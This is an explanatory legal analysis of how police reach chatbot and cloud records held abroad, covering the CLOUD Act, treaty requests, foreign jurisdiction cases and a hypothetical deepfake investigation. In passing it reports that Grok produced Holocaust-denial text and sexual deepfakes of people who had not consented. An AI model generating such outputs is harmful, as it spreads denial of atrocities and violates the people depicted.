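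Google split each user's files into pieces, stored the pieces in several countries and moved them automatically to improve performance. Only a legal team in the United States could retrieve them. According to *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* (Schwartz, 2018), Thomas Rueter, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, ordered Google to hand over the data in 2017 because Google would retrieve it, and the FBI would read it, in the United States. Courts in California, Wisconsin and Washington, D.C., reached the same result that year.

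Rueter also worried about what would happen if he refused. In the Microsoft case, US authorities could have asked Ireland for help under a treaty. With Google's data, he wrote, "no one knows which country to ask", and the pieces might have moved before anyone found them.

Schwartz thinks the courts paid too little attention to the technical differences between the two networks. These differences explain why Rueter found location unhelpful. But they don't fully explain the opposite results, because Microsoft would also have lost if the Second Circuit had asked where the company's staff could open the emails.

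### What the CLOUD Act changed

The Supreme Court agreed to hear the Microsoft case, but Congress settled the matter first. On 23 March 2018 it passed the CLOUD Act, which added section 2713 to title 18 of the US Code. *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, as the section is titled, requires a provider of an "electronic communication service or remote computing service" to meet its duties to "preserve, backup, or disclose" data within its "possession, custody, or control". These duties apply whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

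Prosecutors then obtained a new warrant for the same emails. On 17 April the Supreme Court declared the old dispute moot in a three-page unsigned opinion, according to *Justices officially declare Microsoft email case moot* (2018). The Court therefore never decided whether Microsoft had been right about the earlier law.

Section 2713 only extends duties that the Stored Communications Act already imposed, so it creates no new kind of order and does not lower the standard for getting one. It covers only the two kinds of service it names. It does not give American courts power over a foreign company without a sufficient link to the United States, and it does not mention encryption. A separate part of the CLOUD Act allows agreements under which foreign authorities can send orders directly to American companies.

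### Three ways to build a cloud

Schwartz divides clouds into three designs, which he defines from the viewpoint of a company with its headquarters in the United States.

| Design | How it works | Before the CLOUD Act | After the CLOUD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shard | The network scatters pieces of a file across countries and keeps moving them | Courts ordered Google to produce data it could retrieve from the United States | The same result, now based on control |
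| Data Localization | The company keeps data in one country or region | The Second Circuit protected Microsoft's emails in Dublin | Foreign storage gives no protection if the company controls the data |
| Data Trust | An independent foreign trustee manages the data and access to it | The US company could argue that it had no access | The US company may still lack control, so US authorities might have to ask the trustee's country for help |

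Microsoft's Irish service was only partly localized. Under full localization, nobody can open the data from outside the country where it is stored. Such a restriction would have strengthened Microsoft's case in 2016, but it would help less now because a parent company can usually tell a foreign subsidiary's staff to retrieve a file.

A data trust is a more serious obstacle to such an order because the trustee does not take instructions from the American company. Microsoft opened a German cloud of this kind in 2016, with a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary as trustee, and closed it in 2021. Schwartz predicted that such designs would let customers outside the United States avoid American access rules. The arrangement is awkward for a chatbot because the provider's computers have to read each request to answer it.

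The provider in the invented case has a partly localized cloud. It keeps the chat history in Ireland and the backup in Germany, but presumably its engineers in California can open both. In 2016, storing the records abroad might have protected them from a US warrant in New York, where the Second Circuit's ruling applied, but after March 2018 it would not have protected them anywhere in the United States.

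### The American test, step by step

An American court must have jurisdiction over a company before it can order the company to hand over data. This is easy to show for a provider based in California. A foreign company may also be subject to the court's jurisdiction if it has an office in the United States or does enough business there, but the court has to examine those links case by case.

The company must also offer one of the two services the Act covers, and it must have possession, custody or control of the data. US courts differ somewhat on what counts as control. Some ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the data, while others ask whether it could obtain the data in practice. A California company that keeps its own users' chats in rented Irish storage would meet either test.

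The legal demand prosecutors must use depends on the data they want. A subpoena is enough for basic subscriber details such as a name, an address or a payment method. For most other records that do not reveal contents, prosecutors need a court order based on specific facts. To get contents, they generally need a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime.

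The Stored Communications Act's text requires a warrant for contents in electronic storage for 180 days or less, but allows weaker demands for some older material (U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*). Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, call these rules antiquated and propose a single warrant requirement. In practice, large technology companies have mostly insisted on a warrant for all contents since 2010, when a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution protects stored emails.

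A company can still object that disclosure would break another country's law. The CLOUD Act created a procedure for this objection, but it covers only customers who are neither Americans nor US residents, and only the laws of countries that have an agreement under the Act. The judge weighs both countries' interests, the likely penalties and whether investigators could get the data another way. In other cases the company must rely on comity, the older principle that courts should respect foreign law where they reasonably can. European limits on disclosure can therefore be relevant, but they do not automatically defeat an American warrant.

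### Whether the Act covers a chatbot company

The second step is uncertain for AI companies because Congress wrote the definitions four decades ago. An electronic communication service lets users send or receive communications, as an email service does. A remote computing service offers computer storage or processing to the public over a communications network. In the 1980s, for example, a business might have sent its payroll to an outside computer, which is not very different from sending a prompt to a distant data centre and receiving a picture.

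Pell and Salgado argue that the Act does not require a second human participant, so typing to a chatbot can count as communicating even though a chatbot is not a person. Pfefferkorn (2026) endorses their argument in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*. She adds that courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than twenty years, and have also treated search queries as contents. She therefore regards both the prompt and the model's answer as protected contents.

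A better objection is that the company may use the chats for its own purposes. The Act protects contents held by a remote computing service if the provider holds them only to store or process them for the customer. In a 2024 opinion published by California Courts, a state appeals court applied a similar idea to Meta and Snap. A man awaiting trial, accused of killing his brother, wanted social media records, and the companies said the Act forbade disclosure. The court held that the companies fell outside the Act because they could access and use customers' information for their own business purposes.

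If other courts accept that reasoning, it could exclude from the law a chatbot company that trains its models on consumers' chats. Business accounts might still have protection if the provider promises not to use their contents. An article on the legal site Lawfare criticises the California ruling and argues that Congress defined the covered services broadly so that the law could keep up with technology. The business lobby has asked the California Supreme Court to reject the appeals court's reading. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) lists that case as pending.

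No published ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to decide whether a chatbot company is covered. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that lawyers at a 2026 privacy conference thought many chatbots probably qualify as both kinds of service, but conceded that a court could disagree because the definitions are outdated. The same definitions affect American foreign intelligence surveillance, so a ruling on chatbots could matter beyond criminal cases (Pervaiz, 2026).

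Two other rulings on AI records concern legal privilege and do not settle the provider's status. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff held that a defendant's exchanges with a consumer AI tool were not protected as confidential legal material, according to Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* (2026). In June a New York state judge blocked a civil subpoena for someone's ChatGPT records because she considered them protected preparation for a lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

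#### If the company is neither kind of provider

Section 2713 would not apply to a chatbot company outside both definitions, but prosecutors might still be able to get its foreign records. They could use an ordinary grand jury subpoena, which, under the reasoning in the Marc Rich case, would cover records the company controls abroad. The chats might even be easier to get, because the Act's warrant requirement would not apply either.

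The Fourth Amendment could fill that gap. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a search under the amendment includes a government intrusion on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The conference panel argued that chats deserve at least as much protection as the phone location records for which the Supreme Court required a warrant in Carpenter v United States (2018). Chats often contain more intimate information than a map of someone's movements. But the user in Toronto is a foreigner outside the United States and may not be able to rely on the amendment. In 1990 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico.

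The company would also be freer to help foreign police. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains that the Act generally bans covered providers from disclosing contents. That ban is the main reason French police usually need American help to get messages from an American company. If it did not apply, the provider could choose to send the Toronto chat to Lyon without an American warrant, subject to its contracts and any other privacy laws.

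### The first warrants for chatbot records

In October 2025, a court in Maine unsealed the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data. Agents from Homeland Security Investigations wanted to identify the administrator of several hidden websites for child sexual abuse images. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) reported on the case, and *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (Winston & Strawn, 2025) identifies it as United States v Hoehner.

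An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator, who mentioned using ChatGPT and repeated some prompts and answers. The agents did not know which account was his, so they asked OpenAI for the account that matched a prompt and answers he had repeated, along with its owner's details, other conversations and payment data. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reports that OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The authorities arrested a suspect.

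Pfefferkorn considers this warrant narrow enough because the answers were so long and distinctive that the search was unlikely to identify the wrong person. She is more worried about warrants for everyone who typed a common prompt. OpenAI's policy requires requests to identify an account unambiguously, but in this case the company searched by the text of a chat, which shows that it can find at least some users without a name or account number.

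The agent cited the disclosure section of the Stored Communications Act in the application, which suggests that the government considers OpenAI a covered provider, but did not specify which kind. Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from an application for emails, so the citation is weak evidence of a settled government position.

In another case, the FBI used a warrant to obtain a known suspect's Grok prompts from its developer, xAI. That warrant remained sealed, so Pfefferkorn could not tell which law it relied on. OpenAI and xAI both received warrants, but their disclosure policies differ. OpenAI says it discloses contents to police only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. Its *Government requests for user data* describes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. xAI's policy refers more loosely to a subpoena, court order or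 warrant.

Such requests were still rare when the first warrant became public. OpenAI had reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half.

### How Belgium and Canada reach foreign companies

Belgium also used a company's control over data to reach data abroad, years before the United States passed the CLOUD Act. In 2007 a Belgian prosecutor asked Yahoo to identify the people behind email accounts used for fraud. Yahoo, an American company with no office or staff in Belgium, told the prosecutor to ask the United States for help. After a long series of appeals, Belgium's Court of Cassation upheld Yahoo's criminal conviction in 2015. It reasoned that Yahoo took an active part in Belgian economic life through a ".be" address, local-language pages and advertising aimed at people in Belgium. In the court's view, Belgium was acting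 within its own territory when it required a company doing business there to disclose data.

Belgium went further in 2012, when a judge ordered Skype, then based in Luxembourg, to help police listen to suspects' calls. Skype replied that it was technically unable to do this and that Belgium should ask Luxembourg. A court fined it 30,000 euros, and the Court of Cassation rejected its final appeal in 2019. The courts rejected technical impossibility as an excuse because Skype had designed the system itself. An AI company that deliberately gave up access to its users' chats could face the same argument in Belgium, although an order for existing records requires less of a company than a live wiretap does.

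Canadian courts have relied on a similar idea, which they call a "virtual presence". In 2018 the British Columbia Court of Appeal allowed police to obtain a production order against Craigslist, an American advertising site with no physical presence in Canada. In Re SPVM, Montreal police investigating alleged child pornography offences wanted a Quebec user's data from Snapchat. The Quebec Superior Court allowed the order even though the company stored the data in California and it was not accessible from Canada, as McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police* explains.

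The Canadian lawyer's article argues that the Craigslist case should not have become a model. Craigslist had already promised to comply if police brought it an order, so nobody had a strong reason to contest jurisdiction. The article also criticises the appeal court for treating an order to a wholly foreign company as if it had no effect on another state's sovereignty. Shurson requires jurisdiction over the provider, but this does not resolve the problem because the dispute is about how strong the provider's connection must be.

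#### OVHcloud and the Canadian charges

A case against the French cloud host OVHcloud is testing how far Canada will take this approach. On 19 April 2024, in a national security investigation, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police obtained a production order that named both OVH's French parent company and its Canadian subsidiary. The police wanted subscriber details and metadata, but not the contents of any communications, for four internet addresses connected to servers in France, the UK and Australia.

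The subsidiary said it did not control the parent's records. The parent said it did not operate in Canada and that a French blocking law prohibited disclosure. France offered to process a treaty request quickly. A judge in Ottawa upheld the order against both companies. He found that the parent had a virtual presence through its Canadian data centres and its website, which presented OVH as one global business. He also found that the subsidiary had enough control because it had helped police obtain foreign records before. He considered the treaty optional and the risk of a French prosecution small.

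His finding about the subsidiary is difficult to defend. A parent can usually order its subsidiary to hand over a file, but a subsidiary cannot normally order its parent to do so. OVH Canada once persuaded a related company to cooperate, but this shows only that the other company was willing. The parent clearly had the records, so the order against it depends instead on whether a website and a subsidiary's data centres are enough to put a French company under a Canadian court's authority.

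OVHcloud (2026) announced on 31 July that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and obstructing justice. The companies intend to contest the charges. OVHcloud says France could still process a treaty request within weeks. Canada can enforce a fine against the subsidiary's property in Canada, but collecting one from the parent in France would probably require French cooperation.

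### Serving the provider or the cloud host

OVHcloud is a cloud host, so police could use its records to find out who rented a server, but not necessarily who used an app on it. If the police investigating the deepfake served an order on the host in Ireland, the host might be able to name the California provider as its customer, but it would probably not know which of the provider's users lived in Toronto.

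The provider is the better company to serve because it can match the user to an account, find the chat and decrypt it, while the host may hold the same data only as encrypted blocks on a disk. Since 2017, the US Justice Department has advised prosecutors to ask a business directly for its cloud data where practical, unless this would endanger the investigation. If the provider is a suspect, its host may be a useful alternative, since the provider could delay handing over evidence or destroy it.

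Using a subsidiary gives an American provider little protection from these orders. Microsoft could retrieve the emails stored in its Dublin data centre even though a wholly owned subsidiary ran it. In a 2025 Quebec case, a court held that Toronto-Dominion Bank had enough control over a foreign subsidiary to produce its records. A subsidiary would offer more protection if it could legally and practically refuse its parent's instructions, but few parent companies would want that.

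Encryption keys held by the customer are more effective, because police would have to get the key or the original data from the customer. This protection is strongest when the order goes to a host that only stores data. A chatbot provider may keep another copy in a safety log, so investigators should ask which records the customer's key covers.

#### How much foreign computing American companies operate

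A state can use its own cloud companies to reach data centres abroad. To estimate how often this might be possible, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States for *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* They searched 193 countries with an AI search tool, supplemented by ordinary searches, and found projects in 123. They checked each project by hand before including it. They also recorded the nationality of each project's operator, defined as a company that ran the data centre or provided cloud services there.

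American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, which the researchers used as a rough measure of computing capacity. Among projects reported to involve AI, they operated 27%, or 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects and 5% by value, while domestic companies operated 10% of all projects and 11% by value.

The operator is unknown for 53% of the projects, which represented 36% of the value. Among the rest, American companies operated about three-quarters by value. That share could be too high if public reports are more likely to name a well-known American company than a local one. The data also includes planned projects, ends in 2024 and probably misses many facilities in China. Investment is an imperfect measure of capacity because building costs differ between countries.

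These figures do not show how much data a US warrant can reach. An American operator may be unable to decrypt its customers' files. Richardson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they distinguish a legal claim from actual control. An American AI provider may also rent space from a foreign operator and still control every chat it stores there. Norway was one of only five countries where the researchers found both American and Chinese operators, but for the deepfake records, the nationality of the operator in Norway matters less than the provider's location in California.

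### The records in Ireland, Germany and Virginia

Suppose US prosecutors have a suitable investigation and serve a warrant on the provider ten days after the request. The user deleted the chat on the second day, but the provider has not yet erased it from its main database in Ireland. Because the provider can still retrieve the chat, it should have to produce both the conversation and the picture, even if another company owns the Irish data centre.

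After 60 days, only the German backup still contains the chat. The provider might object to the work of restoring one conversation from a large backup, but it could not defeat the warrant just because the backup is in Germany. Prosecutors could reduce the risk of losing the backup by first sending a preservation demand, which under the Stored Communications Act requires the provider to keep existing records for 90 days while prosecutors seek a warrant or court order. They can renew the demand for another 90 days.

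Prosecutors may need a warrant to get the safety flag in Virginia, even though it contains no part of the chat. The Act defines contents to include information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, and a score for sexual content arguably reveals the chat's substance. Prosecutors might treat the flag as an ordinary customer record and ask for a court order instead, but a careful prosecutor would include it in the warrant.

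The main obstacle for US authorities is the lack of an obvious American crime. A judge needs probable cause of an offence to issue a warrant for the chat, even though a California company controls it. The United States has no clear jurisdiction to try a Canadian who made a picture of a French woman and kept it. Prosecutors might have a stronger case if the user posted the picture through an American service.

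Canadian courts could probably find that a chatbot company serving users in Toronto has a virtual presence there, and issue a production order for the user's account details, the conversation and the picture once police had reasonable grounds to believe that someone had committed an offence. The company could generally give Canadian police the account details without breaking the American Stored Communications Act, because the Act restricts voluntary disclosure of such records only when they go to American authorities. But if the Act covers chatbots, it would generally forbid the company to send the conversation or the picture without an American warrant or another exception. The company would then have to break one country's law or ask the Canadian police to obtain the conversation and picture through the United States.

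## Asking another state for the evidence under a treaty

Canadian police can spare the company that choice by asking the United States to obtain the conversation and the picture. They would normally ask under a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT), in which states promise to gather evidence for each other's criminal cases. Officials in the requested state do the work under their own law, so nobody acts across a border without permission. But many officials handle the request, and the requested state can refuse it.

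### Why so many requests go to Washington

The Stored Communications Act bans disclosing the contents of messages, with an exception for warrants from American courts. A French or Canadian court order does not qualify unless the country has a special agreement with the United States, so foreign police otherwise need an American judge to issue a warrant for them. Because American companies carry so much of the world's email and chat, foreign police bring cases to Washington that have no other link to the United States, such as the Paris murder in Shurson's example.

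American law allows companies to give foreign police a user's name, email address or login records, but does not require them to. Police therefore often ask the company for these details first and use the treaty only for the contents.

### From a French prosecutor to an American company

France and the United States signed their treaty in Paris in December 1998. According to the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with France on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2000), each country has a central authority that sends and receives requests. France's is the Ministry of Justice, and the United States' is the Attorney General, whose Office of International Affairs handles the requests.

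A French prosecutor or investigating judge writes a request describing the case and the evidence wanted, and has it translated into English. The ministry in Paris sends it to Washington. In an urgent case, an advance copy can go by any route, including the police organisation Interpol, but the original must follow.

Lawyers at the Office of International Affairs check the request and may ask France for more facts. A federal prosecutor then takes it to a judge. For the contents of a chat, the judge must find probable cause, as in an American case. French prosecutors work under a different standard at home, so they may have to explain the link between the account and the crime in more detail than usual.

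If the judge issues a warrant, the company gives the data to the American authorities, who send it to France through the two central authorities. Business records come with a certificate that makes them admissible in the French court. The United States may also ask France not to use the evidence in any other case without American consent. If France agrees, a prosecutor who obtained a chat to convict a user would need that consent to use it against the provider.

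### Grounds for refusal

The French treaty allows a state to refuse a request on two grounds: that the offence is political, or that carrying out the request would harm the state's "sovereignty, security, public order, or other essential interests". A state may also postpone a request that would interfere with its own investigation. Before refusing, the requested state must consult the other state about whether it could help under certain conditions. If it still refuses, it must give a reason.

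Many treaties also require double criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries, at least for searches. The French treaty does not list the absence of double criminality as a ground for refusal, but American law can have a similar effect. A federal judge may issue a search warrant for a foreign authority only if the conduct would be punishable by more than a year in prison if it had happened in the United States. This limit probably also applies to warrants for chats. For example, Holocaust denial is a crime in France, but the First Amendment protects it in the United States, so a French request for a Holocaust denier's private messages would probably fail.

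### How long a request takes

In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Barack Obama reported that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a request, and considerably longer in some cases. A year later, the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention found that response times of six to 24 months seemed normal among the treaty's members. Both figures are more than a decade old.

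Rising demand was part of the problem. The US Justice Department said in 2014 that foreign requests for computer records had increased tenfold in a decade. Requests also take time to reach a judge because officials in two countries have to review, translate and often correct them.

Because data can disappear during the wait, the Budapest Convention lets one member ask another to preserve it quickly, before sending a full request. The requested state must preserve the data for at least 60 days and, once the full request arrives, until it decides on that request. This protects evidence only if investigators act before the company would normally delete the data.

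### Which state to ask

A request for bank records usually goes to the country where the bank keeps them. A prosecutor seeking chatbot records may not know which country they are in, and even a request to the right country may yield only an encrypted disk.

It is usually better to ask the state that has power over the company. Since the CLOUD Act, one request to Washington can reach an American provider's copies in several countries. This solves much of the problem that Judge Rueter described in the Google case, but it sends even more requests to Washington. The approach would not work for a volunteer system like Petals. Investigators might have to send a separate request to every country where a volunteer took part, if they could identify the volunteers.

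### The French investigation of X and Grok

The best-known treaty refusal involving an AI system came in a Paris investigation of X that did not initially concern an AI system. On 12 January 2025 the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office received complaints from a member of parliament and a senior official, both alleging that someone had used X's recommendation algorithm for foreign interference. In July the Paris prosecutor's office (2025) gave the case to the gendarmerie, one of France's two national police forces. The alleged offences were altering the operation of a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that X said it had not complied with French demands for its algorithm and for real-time data on all users' posts.

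Grok became part of the investigation in November 2025. The chatbot had written in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" (Petrequin, 2026, *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"*). Grok later posted that this claim was wrong. In January 2026, prosecutors expanded the investigation to include sexual deepfakes that Grok had made for X users.

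The allegations about sexual images of children concern both Grok and X's moderation. Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk’s X* (2026) describes how X replaced a child-protection tool called SAFER with its own system in 2025. Between June and October, X's France-related reports to the American centre that collects reports of child abuse images fell by 81.4%. The new system may have missed illegal images, but the drop alone does not prove it.

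The list of alleged offences had grown to nine by May 2026, when the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) announced a judicial investigation. The allegations fall into three rough groups.

| Subject | Alleged offences |
|---|---|
| Grok's outputs | Sharing sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented; denying crimes against humanity with Grok's help |
| X's algorithms and data | Falsifying the operation of a data-processing system; fraudulently extracting data; collecting personal data unlawfully; failing to secure it; breaching the secrecy of electronic correspondence |
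| The platform as a whole | Complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of children, some of it linked to Grok; running a platform for illegal transactions |

#### The Paris search and the American refusal

The gendarmerie searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026. DDG (2026), a French law firm, says investigators wanted data on content moderation, technical information about the ranking algorithms and material linked to Grok. The same day, the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) announced it had summoned Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. It also summoned employees to appear as witnesses that week.

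In March the prosecutors told the US Justice Department and the SEC that someone might have stirred up the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing planned for June.

The US Justice Department refused to help France investigate X, according to a letter seen by The Wall Street Journal and summarised in Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026). The department's Office of International Affairs rejected several French requests, including attempts to compel interviews with Musk and other X executives. It described the case as "a politically charged criminal proceeding" meant to regulate an American company's business through prosecution. It also argued that France was using criminal law to regulate "a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions", contrary to the First Amendment.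 An xAI official thanked the department and called the investigation baseless.

Reuters dated the letter to Friday 17 April. The next day, the Paris prosecutors said they had no knowledge of it (Sultan and Hummel, 2026, *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*). They stressed that the French constitution guarantees judicial independence, and said they could continue without the executives. They may well not have seen the letter, because it went to the justice ministry, France's central authority under the treaty.

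The refusal does not fit the treaty's exception for political offences very well, because that exception traditionally covers crimes such as treason and rebellion, not ordinary offences that another government believes prosecutors are pursuing for political reasons. The First Amendment argument fits more easily under "essential interests", a phrase broad enough to give the requested state much discretion.

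But the argument is much stronger for some allegations than for others. American law generally protects a platform's choices about which posts to promote, and it protects Holocaust denial, but it does not protect the distribution of sexual images of children. Since May 2025, a federal law has also made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent. American prosecutors might still disagree that X or its managers were complicit in those crimes. Even so, free speech is a weak reason to refuse all help with the allegations about sexual images, and France might do better with a separate request limited to them.

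France has little chance of overturning the refusal in court. In 2008 the International Court of Justice found that France had breached a treaty with Djibouti by rejecting a request for evidence without giving reasons, but it did not order France to hand over the evidence. The Court could hear that case only because France consented, and the United States would be unlikely to consent in a similar case.

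#### What France could still do

The refusal closed France's main legal route to compelled interviews in the United States. If the Justice Department applied the same reasoning to requests for X's internal messages or Grok's logs, France couldn't use American warrants to get those either. But French authorities could still use what they had seized in Paris, public posts, and evidence from victims. They could also ask other countries for help, including Ireland, where X has its European headquarters.

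French investigators can demand documents directly from companies, but this power may have little effect on a company determined to resist. Swire, Hemmings and Vergnolle (2017) found that prosecutors and judges could require information from any person, but the fine for not answering promptly was then only 3,750 euros.

Musk and Yaccarino did not attend their voluntary interviews on 20 April, and they had no duty to. Even a witness who ignores a compulsory summons served under the treaty faces no penalty, unless they later travel to the requesting country, receive a new summons there and ignore that too. Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, contrasts Musk with Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, whom French police arrested when he flew into Paris in 2024. Durov is a French citizen, whereas Musk is an American with his government's support. The easiest way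 for Musk to avoid arrest is to stay out of France.

On 6 May the prosecutors opened the judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. They asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies (X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and X AI) under formal investigation, a status France gives to suspects against whom there is serious or consistent evidence. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains that if the suspects ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation. The case could then move forward without them, and France can also try defendants in their absence. But a French warrant would not oblige the United States to arrest anyone.

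According to Noude (2026) in *Elon Musk*, Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, used a book due out in September to repeat the call to place Musk under formal investigation. By early December, the judges had not publicly announced a decision.

### Voluntary disclosure and the Tumbler Ridge shootings

Police do not need a treaty if a company volunteers information. OpenAI did so after the deadly shootings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, although it had first identified the perpetrator's account as a concern eight months earlier.

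O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system detected the perpetrator's ChatGPT account, and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its rules but did not tell the police, because the reviewers had not found evidence of "credible and imminent planning". After the perpetrator's name became public, the company discovered that the same person had used a second account and shared it with the police.

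Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026) reports the British Columbia government's account of the days after the shootings. A provincial representative met OpenAI on 11 February to discuss a possible Canadian office, at a meeting arranged weeks before. The next day, the company asked for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and officials put it in touch. OpenAI did not tell anyone in the government that it might have evidence about the shootings. Premier David Eby later said that police were seeking orders to preserve evidence held by social media and AI companies. Police had good reason to seek these orders even though OpenAI was cooperating, because a company that volunteers some information has not promised to keep the rest.

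O'Leary's letter does not specify whether OpenAI gave police the conversations or only account details. The difference matters if the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, because the Act's emergency exception allows disclosure of contents only to American federal, state and local authorities. Foreign police may therefore need an American agency to request the contents for them. Companies can answer such requests very quickly. After the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris in January 2015, Microsoft said it took 45 minutes to answer an FBI request made on France's behalf.

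OpenAI had relaxed its criteria for reporting users in the months before its letter. A user no longer had to mention the target, method and time of an attack before reviewers could refer the case to police. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

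With these changes, police would probably have learned of the account, though nobody can know whether they would have prevented the attack. But lower thresholds will also send police more conversations from people who never intended to hurt anyone. The company still decides what to report, and other companies may decide differently. French investigators, for example, complained that X had failed to provide even basic subscriber details in several hate speech cases, Reuters reported.

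### Evidence for the defence

A defendant may also need records from abroad, for example to show that someone else planned the crime. Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Data Privacy* that American law gives prosecutors much better access to such records. Most of the treaties are for law enforcement only. The French treaty, according to an explanatory note, gives private persons in the United States no new right to obtain assistance. Yet American police and prosecutors have no general duty to look for evidence of innocence. They must disclose helpful evidence they already have, but the defence has to find any further evidence itself.

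Defendants can ask a court to send a letter rogatory, a request for help from a court in one country to a court in another. The request often goes through embassies and ministries, can take a year or more, and usually cannot override foreign privacy laws. American courts have nonetheless upheld the difference in access between prosecutors and defendants. They reason that a defendant's constitutional right to compel evidence normally does not apply abroad, and that the power to make treaty requests belongs to the government, not the courts.

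The Justice Department replies that other countries might refuse to sign treaties that defendants could use, and that letters rogatory are enough. It also argues that defendants already have access to many of their own records. That is reasonable for chatbot users, who can normally download the chats in their own accounts. But it does not apply to someone who needs another person's chats, or whose account the provider has closed.

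Wexler proposes letting defendants use the CLOUD Act. In her view, Congress treated orders for data abroad as similar to subpoenas, which defendants can already obtain from American courts without a treaty. The main obstacle is that nearly all American courts have read the Stored Communications Act as forbidding companies to give message contents to defendants, even when the data is in the United States. The California appeals court that ruled against Meta and Snap avoided it by finding that the Stored Communications Act did not cover those companies' records.

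The imbalance is smaller in countries where a judge leads the investigation. A French investigating judge must look for evidence both for and against the suspect, and a suspect under formal investigation can ask the judge to seek particular records, including records held abroad. The judge can refuse, but the defence has a way to seek evidence under a treaty.

### A French request for the deepfake records

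Suppose the user in Toronto posts the picture online, and the woman in Lyon complains to French police ten days after the request to the chatbot. A label in the image file identifies the chatbot that made the picture. France now has an offence to investigate and reason to hurry, because the provider will erase the deleted chat from its main database in Ireland about three weeks later.

The prosecutor in Lyon should first ask the United States to have the provider preserve the chat, the backup and the safety flag. The prosecutor could also ask the provider directly for the account holder's name and login addresses, which would point to Toronto, but the provider might refuse.

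The formal request would then go through the authorities in Paris and Washington. It would have to show why the account probably contained evidence about this picture. Double criminality should not be a problem, because publishing such a deepfake can be punished by up to two years in prison under American federal law. If the judge issued a warrant, it would cover the records in all three countries.

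France could also ask the other states, but would get less from most of them.

| State | What France could request | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | All the provider's records, wherever it stores them | Showing probable cause, and the wait |
| Ireland | The chat history | The cloud host may be unable to decrypt it |
| Germany | The backup | The same |
| Norway | Any technical logs still there | They probably reveal nothing about the picture |
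| Canada | A search of the user's phone | The user may have deleted the picture |

The request to Germany could be the quickest because both countries are in the EU. Under a European Investigation Order, German authorities normally have 30 days to accept the request and another 90 to carry it out. But the last backup containing the chat expires about four months after the user made the picture, so even this timetable would be tight if nobody had preserved the data.

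If the American request took ten months and no one had preserved anything, only the safety flag in Virginia would be left. If the evidence were preserved early, the wait would only delay the trial.

A refusal like the one in the X case seems unlikely while the user is the only suspect, because the United States also punishes the conduct. A refusal would become more likely if French prosecutors also began to investigate the California provider. They might therefore prefer to request the user's records before opening a case against the company, although the American authorities could still limit how France used the records.

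## Sending orders directly to foreign companies under agreements and EU law

A treaty request is slow mainly because it goes to a foreign government, which must then get the data from the company. To avoid this delay, the United States and the EU have each created a system that lets investigators send orders directly to companies abroad. The American system works only for countries that have an agreement with the United States, and only the UK and Australia have one in force. The European system has applied since 18 August 2026, so the prosecutor in Lyon could try it.

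### What a CLOUD Act agreement does

A CLOUD Act agreement lifts the Stored Communications Act's ban on giving the contents of messages to foreign authorities, but only for orders from the partner country. Deedman and Propp (2025) point out in *The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement* that such an agreement does not oblige a company to obey those orders. Only the law of the country that issued the order can do that, so a company that ignores a British order risks whatever penalties Britain can impose.

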